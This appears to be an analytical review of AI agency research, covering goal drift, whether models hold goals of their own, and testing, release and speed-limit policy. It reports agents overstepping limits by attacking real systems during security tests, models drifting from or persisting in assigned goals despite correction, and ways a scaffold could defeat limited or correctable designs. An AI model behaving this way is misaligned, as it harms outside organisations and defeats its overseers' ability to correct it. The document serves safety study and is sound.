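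The models' preferences look little like a plan for the world. They chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answer the user would probably not want to hear. Their favourite questions were nearly always ones the researchers had designed to produce the kind of text models write when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for "leisure", but models may just tend to choose the option that leads to text they were already likely to write.

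A system that wants an outcome should also try harder when its effort makes that outcome more likely. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do. They first repeated the ranking procedure with seven models, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they had each model write essays, grant summaries, technical failure reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked high or low, such as saving lives in a particular country. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

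The judges preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers urged the models to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work. The sponsor did affect their work when the prize would fund something plainly harmful. Those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries written with no sponsor.

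The models did no more to bring about the outcomes they ranked higher. They may not have treated the competition as real, or may have kept to their usual standard whatever the prize, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that these rankings already work as goals.

### What counts as drift

Most agents get their goals from a prompt, so researchers have asked how long an agent keeps to a goal it was given. To answer that, they have to distinguish abandoning a goal from adapting to circumstances. An agent that moves a school reunion to another date because the hall has cancelled has not changed its goal. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of an agent fixing a fault in a login system. If the agent also updates a related security library, it is refining its task, but if it starts speeding up unrelated database queries, it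 has drifted. Many cases are less clear, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that testers still have no agreed criterion for telling adaptation from drift.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) avoided much of the difficulty in *Technical Report* by designing a task in which the two goals required opposite actions. An agent managed a simulated investment fund and had to choose between profitable stocks and stocks with low carbon emissions. Its instructions gave it one goal, while news articles and stakeholder emails argued for the other without ordering a change.

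The drift score compares a run under pressure with a run without it:

drift = φ_baseline − φ_pressure

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks matching its assigned goal. If the agent invested 80% of its budget in them without pressure and 60% with pressure, its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A negative result counts as zero. Because the score is relative to the agent's baseline without pressure, an agent that was never good at choosing the right stocks does not count as drifting for that reason alone.

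Researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for 30 simulated quarters. When the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the instructions called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions completely, drift nearly disappeared. Some of the drift under the first instructions may therefore have been a reasonable response to their vagueness, since a human fund manager might also give weight to what the fund's stakeholders wanted.

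In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step toward reducing emissions, then recognise when to switch back. This tests whether an agent starts to treat profit as a goal in itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks after the switch, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16. The agents failed to sell the wrong stocks they already held more often than they bought new ones, and a second score measured this drift through inaction. If an agent ended with 30% of its portfolio in the wrong stocks, compared with 5% in the baseline run, this score would be 0.25.

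### Copying the past

Forgetting does not seem to have been the main reason for the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length, most agents drifted much less. When the researchers kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with a nonsense sentence, agents drifted more as the number of nonsense replies grew. The agents seemed to be copying their own apparent past behaviour. The researchers consider this only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

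If that explanation is right, an agent goes on buying profitable stocks because the record in its prompt shows an agent doing so, and the model continues the record. The agent has not necessarily come to value profit. A new scaffold that cleared the history might remove the apparent goal at once.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored drift by the agent's current holdings, so an agent could recover from a mistake. When the whole budget is invested, this score is the share in the wrong stocks. The newer models showed practically no drift in the original test of 30 quarters under pressure.

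Many of the models tested drifted when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Some kept pursuing the wrong goal, while others identified the right one but failed to sell the stocks that didn't fit it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the versions of the test. A model's tendency to obey its main instructions over a user's conflicting ones did not reliably predict whether it would resist drift.

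In another version of the test, Menon and colleagues had each agent pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its original instructions to say that the goal was low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reason before acting, it usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models. The standard version's persistence therefore looks more like habit than an attempt to defend a fixed goal, though the two are easy to confuse.

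Late-2026 agents seem to keep track of an assigned goal for much longer than earlier agents. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 built video games from scratch, which typically took 2.6 to 7.9 hours and about a thousand model calls. The agents rarely lost track of the goal, although even the best set-up scored only 64.7 out of 100 for making games that worked as specified. But nobody tried to talk the agents out of building a game, so the result doesn't show that they would resist pressure to abandon a goal.

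Staying on task also has a downside for safety. Menon and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot hold a goal for long would also have trouble carrying out a long deception. Better memory for assigned goals removes that limit, and would equally help an agent pursue a goal that nobody had assigned.

### When instructions conflict with training

Drift can also reveal values that training has given a model. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a series of 12 small jobs and a rule that favoured one value over another. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by not re-checking a user's login before sensitive operations. The existing code contained comments with arguments that this was unsafe. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first, but by the ninth job it broke the rule in every run. When the rule favoured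 security and the comments favoured speed, it hardly ever broke the rule.

GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar asymmetries in some of the other experiments, favouring privacy over more useful data and security over convenience. Grok Code Fast 1 instead drifted away from privacy under pressure. Each model therefore had leanings that its instructions did not contain and could not fully override, and these leanings changed what the model did, unlike the rankings of imaginary outcomes.

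This is some of the best evidence here that models have something like aims of their own. But there are several such aims, mostly ones that developers would want, and the models acted on them when comments in the code appealed to them. A system with a fixed goal would look for ways to serve it whether or not anyone mentioned it. The results fit Pope's picture of values that become active in particular situations better than they fit a wrapper-mind, though Saebo and colleagues tested only small codebases and three models, none from late 2026.

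### The same mistake or a different one each time

Steady pursuit of a wrong goal should show up mostly as bias when error is divided in the way that Hägele and colleagues used to compare models. Suppose that a reunion needs 100 chairs, and three agents each place the order in four separate runs:

| Chairs ordered in four runs | Average squared error | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
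|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 80, 80 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| 80, 120, 80, 120 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 100% |
| 80, 80, 100, 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Bias is the distance between an agent's average order and the right number. Variance is the average squared distance between each order and that average. The first agent might be trying to save money, or it might have misread the guest list the same way each time. The second has no consistent tendency to order too many or too few.

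Hägele and colleagues tested models on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, sampling at least 30 answers to each question in most tests. Errors became less consistent as reasoning grew longer, only partly because harder questions take more reasoning. When the researchers divided the answers to each science question into those with more and less reasoning than usual, variance between answers made up a larger share of the error in the group with more reasoning, even though both groups were about equally accurate. Telling models to reason for longer had a much smaller effect, and slightly reduced that share in most models.

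Larger models became more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest, so model size had no such uniform effect. A model's behaviour can become less erratic even as variance accounts for a larger share of its error. For example, if bias² falls from 300 to 40 and variance from 100 to 60, the model is more accurate and less variable, but variance's share of its error rises from 25% to 60%. Something similar happened to the small models that learned to imitate an optimisation procedure.

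Hägele and colleagues predict that capable AI systems will more often cause accidents than steadily pursue a wrong goal. That is reasonable for the kinds of task they measured, but those tasks had clear right answers, and they did not think that training had rewarded the wrong thing on them. The tests were therefore unlikely to find a wrong goal even if training sometimes produces one. They accept that where training does reward the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. A system with a fixed goal could also use different methods in every run, or pursue the goal so clumsily that most of its error was variance.

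Averaging independent answers reduces variance, to about a tenth with ten answers, without affecting bias. But an agent that has ordered the wrong number of chairs or deleted a file usually can't average that action with nine others, so inconsistency matters more for agents than for chatbots.

The models in the study are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on the leading models of late 2026. *No Reset* (2026) offers a partial check. It gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro a sequence of tasks without clearing their history in between. Average scores hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 but fell for DeepSeek v4 Pro. Results became less consistent from run to run even where the average hardly changed. Longer sessions therefore still seem to make newer agents more erratic. However, the experiment did not separate bias from variance, and an erratic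 agent can still be pursuing the right goal.

### Zeal for an assigned goal

Incidents are harder to interpret than benchmarks, but they show what agents do when the consequences are real. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to it. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a fuller investigation it concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned.

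Anthropic found that its models were reckless, tending to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. They also reasoned in a biased way, discounting or misreading evidence that their surroundings were real. But Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise they had been given, coordinated with other agents, or tried to conceal what they had done. These conclusions do not cover a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported, and Anthropic has examined one of the four cases in less depth than the others. Anthropic is also judging its own models, so it matters that it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

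In these incidents, the agents seem to have been overzealous in pursuing an assigned goal rather than pursuing goals of their own. An agent organizing a school reunion is overzealous if it charges a hall to the school's credit card without permission. If it is assigned to audit the accounts the following week and still diverts money to reunions, it has a goal that nobody gave it. The overzealous agent may do just as much damage, but cancelling the reunion should stop it, whereas an agent with its own goal would try to work around the cancellation.

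By this test, the evidence mostly points to zeal. An internal research model stopped its attack once it identified its surroundings as real, although repeated trials suggested this was partly luck. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but assumed the exercise allowed the attack, and it went ahead much less often when researchers added signs that it was not authorised. Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying, because clearer evidence that its surroundings were real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

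An agent that stops when it learns that its task does not permit an action is still guided by that task. This doesn't rule out a hidden goal, since a system with one might also stop to avoid attention, but these cases can be explained without one. Arike and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes try to preserve their trained values without being told to, and eagerness to complete a task cannot explain that behaviour.

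The distinction is not entirely clear-cut, because recklessness is itself a lasting trait. A model that pushes too hard on whatever task it gets has a tendency of its own, probably acquired in training. Unlike a terminal goal, this tendency is not directed at a particular outcome. It is closer to the over-persistence that Dang and colleagues found in their small model than to LawZero's implicit agency, where the drive comes from inside the model and does not depend on the task.

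The trait also seems changeable. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the lower figure may not predict what they would do on a real network. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally decreased across its released models, and that more alignment training reduced it further.

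## What does the evidence imply for testing, release and design?

A safety test measures a model in one scaffold, with one token budget and the methods available on one date. People may then use the model for years with better scaffolds, bigger budgets and further training. In 2023, *The Agency Overhang* suggested that GPT-5, which did not exist yet, might pose little risk by itself but show dangerous abilities once somebody plugged it into a powerful scaffold. Developers build most scaffolds to work with any model, so a better scaffold can also improve models that passed their tests long ago.

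### Leaving a margin

Testers can allow for later improvements with an elicitation margin, the gap between the score that would be dangerous and the score at which they raise the alarm. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when agents built on it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and testers expect later methods to add 15 percentage points. They then have to raise the alarm at 45%. They should treat a model that scores 50% as dangerous, even though it is below the danger line on the day of the test.

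The right margin depends on how long the test result has to hold. If better methods add 15 points every year, the same danger line leads to very different alarm scores:

| How people get the model | Time the result must cover | Margin | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the developer's servers, with a new test every 4 months and 2 months to respond | 6 months | 7.5 points | 52.5% |
| From the developer's servers, with a new test every 10 months and 2 months to respond | 12 months | 15 points | 45% |
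| As a download that stays in use for three years | 36 months | 45 points | 15% |

Real gains won't arrive so evenly, and they are hard to estimate. One approach, used in Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), is to make separate forecasts for agents with little elicitation and for agents with optimised scaffolds, tools and prompts. The gap between the two forecasts is a rough estimate of the margin.

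An average gain can be a poor guide, though, because most scaffold edits add a few points but removing one obstacle can add far more, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on BrowseComp-Plus. Suppose there is a 90% chance that later methods add 5 points and a 10% chance that they remove some obstacle and add 50. The expected gain is 9.5 points, but a margin of that size would be too small one time in ten. A 50-point margin would cover both cases, but it would set the alarm at a score of 10% and flag nearly every model.

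Testers can do better by reading the failed runs to find what blocked the model. If most of the runs crashed for the same reason, testers can fix the fault and test again. They should also test a version of the model trained further on good demonstrations, because in experiments with password-locked models, demonstrations recovered hidden ability much more reliably than prompts did.

Margins also make tests go out of date sooner. With a 15-point margin, the hacking test stops ruling out danger once a model scores 45%. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers justify releasing models partly by putting an upper bound on the risk, and that such bounds are getting hard to establish. It suggests testing models on unsolved problems. That would keep the tests hard, but a model that fails to prove a new theorem might still be able to hack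 into a bank.

### What developers have committed to

According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, developers use their safety frameworks to specify in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and to explain how test results affect decisions about development and release. The report describes one kind of test that suits agents better than a set of questions. To assess the risk of a biological attack, testers might ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with access to the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. This kind of test covers a whole task, and the novices work out for themselves how to get the model to help. But the result applies only to the tools they had at the time.

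Anthropic has moved away from fixed thresholds that trigger a pause. The first version of its safety policy, from 2023, set capability levels and the protections each would require. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, explaining that capability levels set in advance had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a section on regular Risk Reports that includes rules for outside review.

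Regular reports have an advantage when there may be an overhang, because each can take account of methods developed since the last one. Anthropic planned to publish them every three to six months, about the interval in the first row of the table. But a report involves more judgement than a score does, so it is harder for outsiders to tell when the company should have stopped.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed). Its listed limitations include "Models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe" and "Relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale", so Anthropic accepts that either could make its assessment wrong.

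How much outside evaluators can find depends on their access. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum discussion of a model from 2024, inferred that the UK's AI Security Institute had received only shallow access to the model. Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The writer would not have been surprised if testers with shallow access missed dangerous abilities that users later found, since users have far more time and can try newer methods. In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic, which he leads, to giving evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its training processes as well as its finished models. Evaluators with that access can more easily see how much ability a little more training adds.

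### Models that nobody can recall

If a new scaffold makes a hosted model dangerous, its developer can test it again, restrict what it does, watch for misuse or withdraw it. None of this works once people have downloaded the model, and they can also train it further. A few dozen long demonstrations may be enough to make it much better at one kind of agent work. Before releasing a model's weights, developers would therefore have to test it after training away its refusals and giving it the best agent training they can, and add a safety margin for improvements people might invent while copies remain in use.

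A margin of three years or more would rule out releasing almost any capable model, which may be too strict. By the time someone finds a scaffold that makes an old model good at hacking, defenders may have much stronger models and may have fixed the flaws it could exploit. But if a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, newer models do little to make that guidance less harmful. A developer could reasonably use a large margin for dangers like this and a small one for dangers like hacking. Thieves could steal a hosted model and run it themselves, as they could a downloaded one, so the smaller margin for hosted models depends partly on good security.

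### Would a pause make the next jump larger?

*The Agency Overhang* argues that the way to keep the gap small is to stop training more powerful models. The opposing worry is that scaffolds would keep improving during a pause, and the first model trained afterwards would benefit from all those improvements at once. Either view can be right, depending on whether the model or the scaffold is lagging.

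Suppose an agent is only as good as the weaker of two things: the model's skill at short tasks, and its preparation for long ones, meaning its scaffold and agent training together. With invented scores, two years might go like this:

| Situation | Short-task skill | Preparation for long tasks | Agent's ability | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 | 20 | 20 | 30 points of skill |
| Training continues | 90 | 40 | 40 | 50 points of skill |
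| Training pauses, preparation improves slowly | 50 | 40 | 40 | 10 points of skill |
| Training pauses, preparation improves fast | 50 | 80 | 50 | 30 points of preparation |

*The Agency Overhang* assumes something like the third row, where a pause shrinks the gap. In the fourth row, a new model with a skill of 90 would immediately raise the agent's ability from 50 to 80. AutoGPT's history was a little like this, since its loop was ready years before models could use it well. But scaffolds alone have mostly brought small gains, and much of an agent's preparation comes from further training, so a pause on all training would probably look more like the third row. A pause that stopped pretraining but allowed reinforcement learning could lead to the fourth.

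Another disagreement is about what happens when a pause ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a laboratory that resumes larger training runs would catch up with the old trend or only return to its old rate of progress. If a laboratory pauses for a year and then returns to its old rate, it stays a year behind the old trend. To catch up in three months, it would have to make fifteen months of progress in that time, five times the usual speed.

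Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept that almost every way of slowing down creates some overhang. Limiting training runs leaves better algorithms unused, moving computing power to other work leaves chips that a company could move back, and delaying releases leaves finished models unreleased. They argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful on balance only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevents. A government could also lift the limits gradually, or keep them. This seems right, but it means the case for a slowdown depends on what people do with the extra time.

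Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models could not yet act coherently as agents. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. *The Agency Overhang* proposed that laboratories study similarly weak agents, starting with GPT-3. Today's agents drift, persist too long and ignore evidence in ways that GPT-3 could hardly have shown, which supports Amodei. But the post's plan was to understand weak agents before strong ones existed, and that is no longer possible.

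Amodei (2026) now wants to slow development without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. On the same day, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new advanced models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues instead for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. Their conclusions depend more on a disagreement about how to reduce the risk than on any estimate of the overhang. Lifland expects that making the risk very small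 would take many years, while Amodei thinks the right choices can do it.

### What should a speed limit measure?

Many proposed rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, often 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less, including some that set new performance records. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10²⁶ threshold alone would miss some capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June.

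Training computation is a poor guide to ability because algorithms improve and some kinds of training add much more ability per operation than others. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a version with additional training in reasoning and more time to answer. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of hard science questions, and o1-high scored 77% with a small amount of extra computation.

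In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user worries that Anthropic's figures undermine international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, since smaller clusters may be enough to train dangerous models. A commenter replied that the disclosure covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may well have used more.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a measure closer to what a model has learned. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing models by how well they predict text they have not seen:

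L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. L is the log-perplexity, or loss, and a lower value means better prediction. At a loss of 0.7, the model's uncertainty is on average about the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens, because *e*^0.7 is about 2. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's measure. He wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

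Different companies' losses per token are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 300, the loss per token is 0.75 for a model that splits the page into 400 tokens and 0.5 for one that splits it into 600. Dividing the total loss by the number of words would fix this. Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that could never write the letter "Z" would have an infinite loss, however capable it was otherwise, and subtler tricks could be difficult to spot.

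The main problem with using loss to measure an agency overhang is that it is measured before reinforcement learning, the stage that does most to turn a model into an agent. Kaplan (2026) makes this objection for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital reports that three Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. These comparisons are rough because the index scores come from different test set-ups.

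A limit on loss alone might encourage companies to close the agency gap faster. Kaplan expects they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit as a start, though they think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

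Loss may nevertheless be useful as a warning of unused ability. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times the earlier rate. Measures of ability did not accelerate nearly as much. The newer models may have learned things that post-training has not yet brought out. Alternatively, the same fall in loss may now bring less benefit, or the test text, which comes from OpenAI's own code, may be unrepresentative. Testers could investigate by giving old and new base models the same agent training and comparing the gains.

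In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) instead propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to improving AI. Companies would log what their chips do, publish the totals about every two weeks and let an auditor check them. In their example, the share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% of computing power goes to serving customers. Unlike a limit on loss, this would cover reinforcement learning and experiments with new algorithms. But customers also build scaffolds, and they would have more computing power for doing so.

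### Could a simple scaffold undo a safer design?

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* treats agency as the source of the deception, blackmail and resistance to shutdown that researchers have seen in experiments. If that is right, developers could reduce the risk by building systems with less agency, or with a kind that people can control. The evidence on overhangs suggests that developers should also check how much work it would take to turn any such system back into an open-ended agent.

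The simplest design is an agent limited in task and duration, like one of Drexler's AI services. Suppose an agent can spend only half an hour planning a school reunion. A user could write a loop that starts a new session every half hour and tells the agent to read the last session's notes and continue. Each session would stay within the limit, but the series could run for months. A developer that hosts the model can make this harder by capping a customer's total use and requiring a person to approve payments or messages. If the model is downloaded, whoever runs it can delete the limit from the scaffold.

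The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), proposing a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without acting. One part would produce theories about the world from data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. The system would have no goals of its own to pursue through its answers.

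A short program could still turn accurate predictions into actions. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far, *a* a possible next action and *G* the outcome that someone wants, such as the reunion taking place. The program asks for the probability of *G* after each possible action, carries out

a* = argmax P(G | a, h)

and repeats. The expression "argmax" means the action with the highest probability. An ordinary language model could suggest the actions to compare. This is the danger that *LLMs as a planning overhang* describes, and better predictions would make the resulting agent more capable.

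The design would still help, because the goal would be in the program, where people can read and change it, and the predictor would have no goals of its own that could lead it to resist the change. With 50 possible actions at each of 200 steps, the loop would also send the predictor 10,000 closely related queries, which the company hosting the model could notice. So a Scientist AI addresses the risk of a system acquiring its own goals much better than the risk of people supplying bad ones, and its safety depends on controlling access to the predictor.

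Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using such a system as a guardrail that blocks another agent's action if the predicted chance of harm is too high. Over a long task, the limit for each action has to be very strict. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of serious harm, the chance of at least one causing serious harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The guardrail would have to assess the risk of the whole plan as well as each step.

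A third approach accepts that people will build agents and tries to keep their goals open to correction, as in Russell's proposal for systems that stay uncertain about what people want. Such a system is already an agent, so a scaffold would only need to disable correction, either by withholding the message to stop or by starting a new copy whenever the old one stops. Further training could also make the system stop accepting correction. A system that accepts any goal from whoever controls it would also accept an open-ended goal from someone who stole it.

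Correction can fail without such interference. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, apparently out of habit, after researchers rewrote its goal. Developers who rely on correction should therefore test it by changing an agent's goal halfway through long tasks, in several scaffolds, and checking both whether the agent agrees to the change and what it does next.
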